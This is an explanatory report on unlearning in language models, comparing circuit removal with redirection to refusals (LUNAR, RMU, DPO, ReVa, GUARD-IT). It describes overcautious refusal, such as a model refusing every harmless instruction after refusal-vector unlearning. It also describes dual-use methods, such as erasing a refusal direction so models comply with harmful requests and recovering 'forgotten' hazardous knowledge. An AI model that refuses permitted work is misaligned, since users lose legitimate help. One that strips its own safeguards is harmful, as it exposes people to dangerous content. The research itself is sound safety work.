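# Two kinds of unlearning in language models: dismantling a knowledge circuit and redirecting its output to a refusal

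## How a model recalls a fact, how it declines, and how forgetting is tested

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on certain examples. Developers of language models use it when someone invokes a legal right to erasure, or when a model has learned hazardous information about pathogens or cyberattacks. Retraining the model from scratch without those examples would achieve this, but few developers can afford to do so for every request. Instead, they usually adjust the trained model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The examples the model should forget are called the forget set, and those it must still handle as before are called the retain set.

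A model can stop answering forget-set questions for more than one reason. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) imagine two checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) with the same accuracy on the forget set. In the first, unlearning has dismantled the machinery that produced the answers. In the second, that machinery still runs, but a later layer turns its output into a refusal token, the token that opens a reply such as "I don't know". Both pass the ordinary tests, but Sadhu and colleagues argue that the second is fragile, because a little further training, a reworded question or compression of the weights may bring its answers back.

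### One question, layer by layer

Take the question "Where was author X born?" and a model that learned the answer, say Lisbon, in training. The model is a transformer, a network built as a stack of layers. It first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. That vector begins the residual stream, a running total at each token's position to which every layer adds something. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$ as

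$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ comes from the layer's attention and $m$ from its multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Whatever "X" and "born" contribute to the answer must travel through it to the last position, where the model produces the next token. Each attention layer has several heads, which do this in parallel with separate weights. The MLP works on one position at a time:

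$$m_i^{\ell} = W_F^{\ell}\,\sigma\big(W_I^{\ell}(a_i^{\ell} + x_i^{\ell-1})\big)$$

The matrix $W_I$ expands the vector, and the nonlinear function $\sigma$ lets some entries through and damps others. The down-projection matrix $W_F$ then brings the result back to the original width and writes it into the residual stream. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If "Lisbon" has the highest logit, the model answers "Lisbon".

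Geva and colleagues tested where along this path the fact appears in two older models, GPT-2 with 48 layers and GPT-J with 28. For each model, they used about 1,200 queries that it completed correctly. They blocked the last position's attention to chosen words, a few layers at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. Blocking attention to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers cut that probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45%.

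They use this and further interventions to describe recall in three steps. Early MLPs enrich the vector at the last token of the subject's name until it encodes many of the subject's attributes. The relation, here "born", reaches the last position in the question. Attention heads in the upper layers then use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the enriched vector. For author X, the vector at the end of the name therefore encodes Lisbon, along with genre and prizes, before the vector at the end of the question encodes Lisbon.

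Geva and colleagues saw this kind of extraction in only about 70% of predictions. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports attention heads that respond only to the relation and promote many candidate attributes at once. On a question about a birthplace, such heads would raise the scores of many cities, so part of Lisbon's lead would not depend on author X, and a model with no information about X might still guess a city.

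Interpretability researchers call a subnetwork that produces some behaviour a circuit. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) treat the model as a graph of connected attention heads and MLPs. A localization method scores each component by its importance to a task, and the components that score above a threshold are edited. A knowledge circuit here is the set of components that together cause the model to recall a given fact. Which components it includes depends on the scoring method. Guo and colleagues distinguish the MLPs that look up a fact from later components that extract and format the attribute. For athletes' sports, they place the lookup MLPs in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B. They suspect methods that score components only by their effect on the output will favour the later components.

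Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, divide recall more coarsely, into two stages. In formation, the earlier layers assemble the answer internally, and in readout, the later layers turn it into words. With author X, formation is over once the vector at the last position has settled on Lisbon, and the remaining layers mostly carry it to the output. Kim and colleagues base this division on an experiment in which they moved internal states between models, and they found the boundary at widely varying depths. Readout is general machinery that is also present in a model with no information about author X. Unlearning that dismantles the circuit therefore has to disrupt formation, whereas redirection leaves formation working and changes what follows it.

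A pilot experiment in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) fits this division. It applied RMU, a method that pushes forget-set activations toward a random vector, at layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, close to the output. Accuracy on the English forget set was 86.0%, about the same as before, and the paper's explanation is that earlier layers had already retrieved the knowledge. Another possible explanation is that the push was too weak. Kim and colleagues mention a variant of RMU that becomes effective at later layers once the strength of the push matches the size of the activations.

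### How a model comes to decline

"I don't know" is an output like any other. A model declines when a token that opens a refusal gets a higher logit than every token that would open an answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, turned this into a measurement. They divided the vocabulary into tokens that begin a deferral and all the rest, and took the difference between the highest logit on each side:

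$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x)$$

$c^*$ is the strongest ordinary token and $a^*$ the strongest abstaining one, so a negative margin means the model leans toward declining. Across ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of the margin before the first word of the reply matched the model's behaviour in 97.6% of cases on average. The components that promote an answer act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention act later, as a correction. This correction is often too weak, and on average 27% of unanswerable questions still had a positive margin.

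In Anthropic's Claude models, declining appears to be the default. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a circuit that is on for any question and makes the model say it has insufficient information, unless features representing a familiar entity inhibit it. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan switches the circuit off, but one about an unknown "Michael Batkin" does not. Ferrando (2024), in *Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models*, found directions in a model's activations that indicate whether it recognizes an entity. Steering along them could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the familiarity check appears to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts. If so, changing only the check could make a model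 decline the question about author X while still retrieving the answer, Lisbon, internally.

Research on refusals of harmful requests supplied a further tool. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the residual-stream activations over each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

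$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t)$$

The activations $x(t)$ come from one layer and one token position, chosen by testing on held-out prompts. The result is a refusal direction. When Arditi and colleagues added it to the activations, models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to describe the health benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous. Erasing the direction stopped models from refusing harmful instructions. Both effects appeared in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

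Later work suggests that a single direction doesn't fully describe refusal. *Minionese* (2026) reviews two findings from 2025, that families of directions can mediate refusal and that a model represents a request's harmfulness separately from the refusal itself. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests beyond a model's capabilities. The directions differed clearly, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated ones). Yet steering along any of them raised the refusal rate in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still uses the difference-of-means method, applying it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with both multiple-choice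 and open-ended questions.

Unlearning usually aims for "I don't know", which is a different refusal from "I can't help with that". *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) isolated an "I don't know" direction in Qwen3-1.7B and describes it as a late-layer commitment to the refusal's opening words. It did not test whether this direction is the same as the one Arditi and colleagues found. There is some reason to doubt a full match, since models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories after Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction.

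### What counts as having forgotten

The standard definition of successful unlearning refers to a model that never saw the forget set. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write $p^*$ for the output distribution of a model retrained without those examples, and define unlearning as the search for

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

where $D$ is some measure of distance between distributions and $\mathcal{P}$ the set that a given method can reach. The model behind $p^*$ is the retrained reference. Its score on the forget set need not be zero. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-3.1-8B model on retain data only, and it still predicted 61% of the forget-set answer tokens when it had the preceding words of each answer to go on, presumably because grammar and the question's own wording give many of them away. An unlearned model that scores far below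 its reference has overshot the target. The definition also covers outputs on every possible input, which no test set does.

Retrained references are practical only where the forgotten material entered late and in small amounts. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, arranged for this by having GPT-4 invent 200 authors, each with a birthplace, a genre, awards and other attributes, and write 20 questions and answers about each. No model had met these people in pretraining, so fine-tuning on TOFU is the only source of the facts, and leaving out 2, 10 or 20 authors produces the reference. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. One of its measures, the truth ratio, divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrased right one, with a correction for length:

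$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a \in A} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $A$ the set of wrong answers and $\tilde a$ the paraphrase. A low ratio means the model still favours the correct answer. A statistical test compares the ratios of the unlearned model with those of the reference model, and its p-value is called the "forget quality". A higher p-value means weaker evidence that the two models differ.

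Two other benchmarks, MUSE and WMDP, recur in this literature. MUSE measures open-ended memorization, and Sadhu and colleagues use its Harry Potter material. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should get about 25% right by guessing. A score near 25% therefore counts as forgetting, and a score of 0% would be suspicious.

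The two checkpoints could pass through such tests as in this table of invented scores:

| Model | Forget-set answers correct | Retain-set answers correct | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 96% | 95% | 61% |
| Circuit dismantled | 2% | 93% | 60% |
| Circuit intact, output redirected to a refusal | 2% | 93% | 60% |

Nothing in the last two rows distinguishes them. Reading the replies is of limited help. The redirected model declines the question about author X, but a dismantled model might also decline, as might a retrained reference that had learned to admit ignorance. Maini and colleagues raised this problem in 2024, asking how anyone could know that information was gone from a model that always abstains. Their truth ratio helps a little more because it scores the right answer even when the model would not give it, but it still relies on output probabilities, which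 are computed after any redirection.

No published pair matches the table exactly. Sadhu and colleagues compared LUNAR, a method that redirects to refusals, with MANSU, their own method for dismantling a circuit, but the two models' scores on WMDP's biology questions differed, falling from 0.763 to 0.621 and 0.430 respectively. A closer match in scores comes from Guo and colleagues, who trained copies of Gemma-7B to forget which athletes play basketball. In one copy they changed the components that an automatic estimate ranked as most important to the output, and in another they changed only the MLPs that look facts up. Accuracy was 0.000 and 0.002 respectively on the prompt used in training, but 0.767 and 0.110 on a multiple-choice version with four sports.

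So two models can show near-identical forgetting on one kind of question and still differ greatly on another. The experiment is a limited test of the puzzle. The right option was always basketball, so a model that had only learned to avoid that word would also score below the 25% expected from guessing. Guo and colleagues also did not train either copy to refuse.

### When only the answer's probability falls

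Their training belongs to a third case, likelihood suppression, which lowers the probability of the forgotten answer without specifying what should replace it. Gradient ascent is the simplest method of this kind. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct text, and gradient ascent runs it backwards on the forget set by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

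where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ after question $x$, and $D_f$ is the forget set. This loss has no floor, so training can go on pushing long after the answer has become improbable, and the rest of the model may deteriorate with it. Negative preference optimization, or NPO, measures the fall against a frozen copy of the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

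$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log\big(1 + \rho^{\beta}\big)\big]$$

In this formula $\rho = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the answer's present probability divided by its original one, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Once the answer's probability is well below its original value, the loss flattens and training lowers it more slowly. Kim and colleagues describe SimNPO as dropping the frozen reference model and normalizing by the length of the answer instead. Sadhu and colleagues say that SimNPO uses the same frozen reference model as NPO, which is hard to reconcile with that description and weakens their explanation of SimNPO's results.

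Any of these methods might damage the knowledge circuit or only weaken its effect on the output, and the loss does not determine which. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's internal states before and after unlearning and found them nearly unchanged through the first two thirds of the layers, then sharply different. This suggests that the model still formed the answer internally, but the evidence is indirect because states can be similar overall and still differ in the small component that carries one fact.

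The field's terminology adds to the confusion. Ren and colleagues classify methods by their designers' intent. Their survey counts gradient ascent and NPO as "removal" and training a model to reply "I don't know" as "suppression", even though they cite findings that many removal methods behave like suppression in practice. This report uses "likelihood suppression" for those of their "removal" methods that lower the answer's probability. Redirection to a refusal falls under their "suppression" category.

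Most published evidence on whether forgotten answers return concerns likelihood suppression, which lowers the answer's probability. Five of the six existing methods that Sadhu and colleagues tested work this way, and only LUNAR redirects to a refusal. If answers return after gradient ascent or NPO, there is reason to suspect they would also return in a redirected model, but that has to be tested separately.

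## How unlearning by redirection to a refusal works

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) introduced the redirection method LUNAR because unlearned models tend to make things up. They trained Llama2-7B on invented contracts between invented companies, then used several methods to make it unlearn one contract. When asked for that contract's effective date, the models that had unlearned it with gradient ascent and NPO gave wrong dates, and so did a model retrained without the contract. The LUNAR model replied that it could not determine the date, in a sentence that named both companies.

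### From declined prompts to one edited matrix

The procedure starts with prompts that the model already declines. Shen and colleagues used either harmful requests or 200 questions that GPT-4 wrote about imaginary countries, creatures and laws. They recorded the output $a(x)$ of the MLP at one layer for these reference prompts, averaged it, and subtracted the average for the forget set:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{ref}}} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x \in D_f} a(x)$$

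Arditi and colleagues built their refusal direction in much the same way, but they used harmless instructions where LUNAR uses the forget set. Adding $r$ to the activation of a typical forget-set question moves that activation into the region where the model declines to answer.

LUNAR adds $r$ to the activation at every token of every forget-set question and uses the sums as training targets. Training then adjusts a single matrix, the MLP's down-projection at that layer, and freezes all other weights. If $a_0$ is the original activation and $a$ the current one, the loss is

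$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LUNAR}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\big\| a(x) - (a_0(x) + r) \big\|_2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\big\| a(x) - a_0(x) \big\|_2$$

The first term pulls forget-set activations to their shifted positions, and the second keeps retain-set activations where they were. In their reimplementation, Kim and colleagues multiplied $r$ by a constant, trying values from 2 to 20.

Once training ends, the shift is part of the weights, so the model runs with nothing added to its activations. LUNAR is therefore not an inference-time method, although the idea of shifting activations comes from research on steering models at inference. In the NeurIPS version of *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), Shen and colleagues attribute a 20-fold gain in efficiency to restricting the change to one matrix.

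A single matrix has to add $r$ to some inputs and nothing to others, and a little algebra shows how it can. Everything before the down-projection $W$ stays frozen, so its inputs $h$ are the same as before. With squared distances, the loss becomes a least-squares problem, and Shen and colleagues give its solution:

$$\widehat{W} = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top A$$

The rows of $H$ are the inputs for all forget-set and retain-set tokens, the rows of $A$ are the corresponding targets, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. If $\lambda$ is zero and the inverse exists, this simplifies to

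$$\widehat{W} = W + u\,r^\top, \qquad u = (H^\top H)^{-1} H^\top m$$

where $m$ has a 1 for each forget-set token and a 0 for each retain-set token. The vector $u$ is a linear detector. Its product with $h$ comes as close to 1 on forget-set tokens and 0 on retain-set tokens as a linear rule allows, and the matrix adds $r$ in that proportion. An input that half resembles the forget set gets half the shift. Shen and colleagues trained by gradient descent instead, because inverting so large a matrix is expensive, so their edits only approximate this formula.

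To choose the layer, Shen and colleagues tried redirection at different layers and compared the replies with two sets of sentences, using the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. The first similarity, $s_1$, is to the desired replies, such as an apology for not having the information. The second, $s_2$, is to refusals for irrelevant reasons, such as danger or ethics. LUNAR edits the layer with the highest $s_1 - s_2$. Subtracting $s_2$ helps avoid layers where a vector built from harmful requests might make the model call a question about a contract dangerous. Shen and colleagues also considered picking the layer that made "I" the most probable first token, but this could produce replies that were little more than "I" repeated.

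### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an activation has just two coordinates, $(s, t)$, where $s$ encodes an author's birthplace and $t$ encodes how strongly the model tends to decline to answer. Author X, from Lisbon, is at $(1, 0)$, and author Y, from Oslo, is at $(-1, 0)$. The later layers turn these coordinates into three logits: $3s$ for Lisbon, $-3s$ for Oslo and $2t$ for "I don't know".

The two authors make up the forget set, so its average is $(0, 0)$. If the declined prompts average $(0, 3)$, then $r = (0, 3)$.

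| | Activation | Lisbon | Oslo | "I don't know" | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author X, before | (1, 0) | 3 | −3 | 0 | Lisbon |
| Author X, after | (1, 3) | 3 | −3 | 6 | I don't know |
| Author Y, before | (−1, 0) | −3 | 3 | 0 | Oslo |
| Author Y, after | (−1, 3) | −3 | 3 | 6 | I don't know |

For author X, the probability of "Lisbon" falls from 95% to just under 5%, and that of "I don't know" rises by the same amount. The difference between the two authors' activations is $(2, 0)$ both before and after. This holds for any shift, since

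$$(a_X + r) - (a_Y + r) = a_X - a_Y$$

LUNAR's loss is therefore lowest when the edited layer still encodes each author's birthplace. Training that blurred the two authors together would raise it.

The birthplace may still be harder for later layers to use, because they first rescale each vector to a standard length, and the shift makes the vector longer. Scaled to length 1, the shifted activations are about $(0.32, 0.95)$ and $(-0.32, 0.95)$, so the gap between the two authors' activations shrinks from 2 to 0.63. With a shift 20 times as large, it would shrink to 0.03.

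### What Shen and colleagues measured

Their main tests used PISTOL, a set of 20 invented contracts with 20 questions about each, and TOFU's fictitious authors. They scored replies by ROUGE-1 recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply. They then combined the forget-set and retain-set scores in a "Deviation Score", the distance from perfect forgetting with perfect retention:

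$$DS = 100\sqrt{\text{ROUGE}_{\text{forget}}^2 + (1 - \text{ROUGE}_{\text{retain}})^2}$$

The table gives their results on PISTOL for LUNAR, a retrained reference, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer. DPO scored best of the five unlearning methods they compared with LUNAR on this benchmark.

| Model | Method | Forget set | Retain set | Deviation Score |
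|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Retrained | 0.341 | 1.000 | 34.1 |
| | DPO | 0.200 | 0.890 | 22.8 |
| | LUNAR | 0.007 | 0.922 | 7.8 |
| Gemma-7B | Retrained | 0.261 | 1.000 | 26.1 |
| | DPO | 0.093 | 0.785 | 23.4 |
| | LUNAR | 0.063 | 1.000 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | Retrained | 0.330 | 1.000 | 33.0 |
| | DPO | 0.242 | 0.957 | 24.6 |
| | LUNAR | 0.017 | 0.943 | 5.9 |

The retrained models score worst in this table, even though they are the standard for successful forgetting. They guess at dates and names, and some of their guesses share words with the right answer, whereas a refusal shares almost none. The Deviation Score therefore favors refusing over behaving like a model that never saw the contract. Kim and colleagues, who include LUNAR's first author, similarly object that a refusal may be desirable for safety but isn't how a model trained without the forget set would behave.

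LUNAR's advantage was smaller on TOFU, with Deviation Scores on Llama2-7B of 14.9 for LUNAR and 15.2 for DPO. LUNAR also worked on common knowledge from pretraining, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. Forget-set scores fell to zero in all three models, and retain-set scores stayed between 0.86 and 0.99. After a second forgetting request, retain-set scores were 0.78 to 0.85.

Kim and colleagues found LUNAR less reliable as the forget set grew. On Llama-3.1-8B, its average forget quality, the p-value from TOFU's comparison with a retrained reference, was 0.62 for two authors, 0.54 for ten and 0.16 for twenty. The result for ten authors varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.41. One of their sample replies contained half of the answer, giving the author Takashi Nakamura's name as "Takashi".

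Shen and colleagues also tried to undo the unlearning. For these tests they redirected several layers instead of one (three in Llama2-7B). Skipping the edited layers raised the forget-set score to between 0.12 and 0.15, and rewording the questions left it below 0.04. Four-bit quantization made a difference only for Llama2-7B. The layer-skipping result is hard to interpret because skipping a layer removes the layer's original computation along with the edit. Many of the replies were garbled, and without the same test on the original model, a low score could mean lost knowledge or a broken network.

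In their most informative test, Shen and colleagues subtracted $r$ from the unlearned model's activations. If training had hit its targets exactly, this would have restored the original activations and therefore the answers. But the forget-set score stayed at 0.000 in two models and reached only 0.160 in the third. They suggest that training stops short of its targets, and that a broad region of activations leads to a refusal, while only a narrow one leads to a specific answer. Activations that land near the target would then still produce a refusal, but subtracting $r$ would not bring them close enough to the originals to recover the answer.

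The effect on the output was also larger than in the two-dimensional example, where "Lisbon" only drops from first place to second. Shen and colleagues computed the average reciprocal rank of the correct answer's tokens, which is 1 if they always come first and 0.5 if they always come second. It was 0.082 for LUNAR on Gemma-7B and 0.611 for the retrained reference. The edit put a refusal at the top of the list and also pushed the right answer well down it. It was clearly not a clean, reversible shift, though these results don't show whether some layer still holds the answer in a usable form.

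### Training the refusal directly

A simpler route is to fine-tune the model on forget-set questions paired with refusals:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDK}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}} \mid x)\big]$$

Here $y_{\text{idk}}$ is some version of "I don't know". The loss depends only on the output, so training may change any weights that help produce the refusal. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found in preliminary experiments that such training tends to link particular wordings to "I don't know", and that the model often doesn't refuse when a question is reworded. A model trained with one variant, IDK+AP, refused many open-ended questions about the hazardous biology in WMDP but kept its high accuracy on multiple-choice versions.

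DPO adds a penalty on the right answer. For each forget-set question, it compares a refusal with the correct answer $y$, and measures both against a frozen copy of the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\log\Big(1 + \Big(\frac{\rho}{\rho_{\text{idk}}}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)\Big]$$

As in the NPO loss, $\rho$ is the correct answer's present probability divided by its original one, and $\rho_{\text{idk}}$ is the same ratio for the refusal. Dropping the refusal term, $\rho_{\text{idk}}$, leaves the NPO loss, apart from a constant factor. Redirection differs from likelihood suppression here only in that term, which specifies what should replace the answer.

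DPO's refusals were often clumsy. When asked what kind of books an author writes, one of Shen and colleagues' models answered, "They can't... they just can't write about that stuff." A refusal can also conceal that a model still ranks the correct answer highly. After DPO on PISTOL, Gemma-7B's replies shared few words with the correct answers, with a score of 0.093, but the correct tokens had an average reciprocal rank of 0.894, so they were still at or near the top of the model's ranking. This was not true of every model, as Qwen2-7B's average reciprocal rank was 0.255.

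### RMU, and what happens when its target is a refusal

RMU also trains activations toward a target, but the target is a random direction. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) writes its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \big\| M_{\theta}(x_f) - c\,u \big\|^2 + \beta\,\big\| M_{\theta}(x_r) - M_{\theta_0}(x_r) \big\|^2$$

where $M_\theta(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $u$ a random vector of length 1 (unrelated to LUNAR's detector), and $c$ the strength of the push. The second term keeps retain-set activations close to those of the original model, $M_{\theta_0}$. RMU works by editing weights: gradient descent on this loss changes the parameters, and in Kim and colleagues' implementation those are the parameters of the chosen layer and the two before it. The random vector appears only in training, and nobody adds it to the activations when the model is in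 use.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared a model's activations before and after RMU. They diverged sharply at layer 8, which the loss had targeted, and their length also jumped there. The post describes RMU as injecting a large "junk" vector whenever the topic is hazardous.

In the two-dimensional example, RMU would give authors X and Y the same target, $c\,u$. If training reached that target, the difference between X and Y would vanish at that layer, whereas LUNAR's target preserves it. RMU is therefore designed to remove more information than LUNAR, though it doesn't always succeed. In Kim and colleagues' examples, one RMU model gave the forgotten name correctly, and another reply began with the right name before breaking down into repeated fragments.

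RMU rarely makes a model decline. Gu and colleagues counted refusals on 1.36% of biology questions after RMU, compared with 1.85% before it. Geometry offers a reason. Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, show that when the number of dimensions $d$ is large, a direction drawn at random is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given concept direction. The chance that their cosine similarity lies further from zero than $\epsilon$ is no more than

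$$2\,e^{-(d-1)\epsilon^2/2}$$

If all directions are equally likely, the chance that a random direction's similarity to a refusal direction exceeds 0.1 is below three in a billion with 4,096 dimensions, as in the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B. RMU draws every coordinate between 0 and 1, which favours one region of the space, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to RMU.

Gu and colleagues' method, ReVa, replaces the random vector with one that does produce refusals. They took a model already unlearned with RMU, extracted a refusal direction from 20 prompts that it declined, and trained forget-set activations toward that direction. The model then refused 60.9% of forget-set questions initially, and 45.4% both initially and on a follow-up. Fine-tuning the RMU model on "I don't know" answers gave a similar initial refusal rate, 63.4%, but the model refused only 26.2% both times. These figures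 measure how stable the refusal is. When the model stopped refusing, it did not necessarily answer correctly, because RMU had already lowered its accuracy on the subject.

Huu-Tien and colleagues studied the side effects. Their method adds a concept vector to the original activation, as LUNAR does, and trains the model to match the sum. They used WMDP's biology and cybersecurity texts as the forget sets and took the refusal vector from a classifier trained to separate harmful from harmless instructions. After unlearning, they gave the models harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and counted the replies that contained stock refusal phrases.

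| Model | Version | Harmless instructions refused | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 3.8% | 58.7% | 63.8% |
| | Random vector | 4.8% | 34.0% | 62.7% |
| | Refusal vector | 100.0% | 31.8% | 62.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 8.6% | 54.4% | 58.4% |
| | Random vector | 9.6% | 26.0% | 54.9% |
| | Refusal vector | 37.5% | 26.7% | 51.7% |

With the refusal vector, Llama-3-8B refused every harmless instruction, yet its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by little more than a point. MMLU is multiple-choice, so a model that refuses all ordinary requests can still do well on it. The retain set probably contributed to the problem, because it consisted of Wikipedia text, which did little to keep the model's activations from changing on user instructions. LUNAR's retain set has questions of the same form as the forget set, so high scores on it rule out the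 model refusing all similar questions. But Shen and colleagues did not report how often their models refused ordinary instructions, so a milder version of this side effect could have gone unnoticed.

Huu-Tien and colleagues concede that their method may only mask knowledge. They also tested whether training was necessary by adding a concept vector for truthfulness at inference and leaving the weights unchanged. WMDP and MMLU scores either both stayed the same or both fell. The vector was applied to every input, so it could not target only the forget set.

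### Redirection without editing weights

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) introduces GUARD-IT, which uses a gate to select the inputs to redirect and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Before use, GUARD-IT groups the forget-set documents by topic and stores the average activation for each group. When a question arrives, a separate small encoder compares it with the groups. If the cosine similarity to any of them reaches 0.55, GUARD-IT rotates the model's activations away from the stored average. Otherwise, the model runs normally. The gate has the same function as LUNAR's detector but is outside the model. Applying one vector to every input instead made a 1-billion-parameter model useless.

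GUARD-IT steers the model away from the forgotten content without steering it toward a refusal. As a control, Turani and colleagues kept its gate but replaced its rotation with a prompt instruction to refuse. They compared the two methods using a score based on the probability of the correct answers, where higher values mean less memorization. GUARD-IT scored 0.68 when the forget set was 1% of TOFU and 0.63 when it was 5%, while the gated refusal scored only 0.13 and 0.14. The instruction left the probability of the correct answers largely intact, and Turani and colleagues count those answers as still recoverable.

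Turani and colleagues acknowledge that both versions keep the forgotten content in the weights. They intend GUARD-IT for models served from a company's own machines, since anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without the gate.

### How far "downstream" is accurate

LUNAR only partly resembles the redirected checkpoint that Sadhu and colleagues imagined, which has an intact knowledge circuit and a refusal added downstream of it. Shen and colleagues say that redirection should work best in the middle of the model, but they don't give the number of any layer they edited. Kim and colleagues, using models of different depths, searched for the best layer between 5 and 26 for TOFU, 14 and 29 for PISTOL, and 13 and 25 for WMDP.

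Whether such a layer comes after the answer has formed depends on the question. The boundary Kim and colleagues measured between formation and readout varies across forget-set tokens, but LUNAR edits the same layer for all of them. If the answer forms before that layer, the edit changes only the readout. If it forms later, the remaining layers compute the rest of the answer from shifted activations.

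LUNAR shifts activations at every position, including the author's name, so an edit in a middle layer changes the vector at the name before the upper attention heads described by Geva and colleagues use it. That vector may still encode the birthplace, as in the two-dimensional example, but the heads might no longer extract it.

LUNAR certainly preserves everything before the edited matrix, because none of those weights change. The early MLPs still enrich the author's name as before. Shen and colleagues chose to edit the down-projection because earlier research had identified it as a place where models store facts, so the edited matrix may itself belong to the knowledge circuit. Kim and colleagues accordingly group LUNAR with the methods that change what a model encodes, rather than those that act only on its output.

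The other methods act at various depths. Fine-tuning on refusals and DPO can change any layer. ReVa worked best at layers 18 and 25, while GUARD-IT intervenes in the first quarter of the model, at layer 8 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Turani and colleagues think this early position suits unlearning because models encode facts about particular people and things early on. Redirection can therefore start well before an answer has formed. Researchers have to measure in each model whether the later layers still assemble the answer. Sadhu and colleagues attempted this for LUNAR by comparing circuits before and after unlearning.

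## What it takes to dismantle a knowledge circuit

Researchers disagree about what counts as removing a fact, so the same unlearned model can pass one group's test and fail another's. The four main standards are that the model matches the retrained reference, that its knowledge circuit has collapsed, that a probe (a small decoder trained on internal activations) cannot recover the fact, and that further training is slow to bring the fact back.

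### Four standards that can disagree

A model can match the retrained reference and still have a working circuit. Suppose three articles in the training data mention that author X was born in Lisbon, and the developer has to delete one of them. A model retrained on the other two will still answer "Lisbon", so an unlearned model that matches it should too. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) illustrates this with a model that classifies shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. After retraining without the forget set, the model still gets the circles right, because plenty of other circles remain in the training data, but it gets the star wrong.

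A model whose circuit has collapsed doesn't necessarily match the reference, a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. Sadhu and colleagues search for the circuit again after unlearning to check whether it has collapsed or the model merely bypasses it. By their measure, SimNPO changed the circuit for WMDP's biology questions more than their own method, MANSU, did. But SimNPO also cut the MMLU score of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.603 to 0.295, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. Retraining without some biology texts would not cause such a loss of general knowledge.

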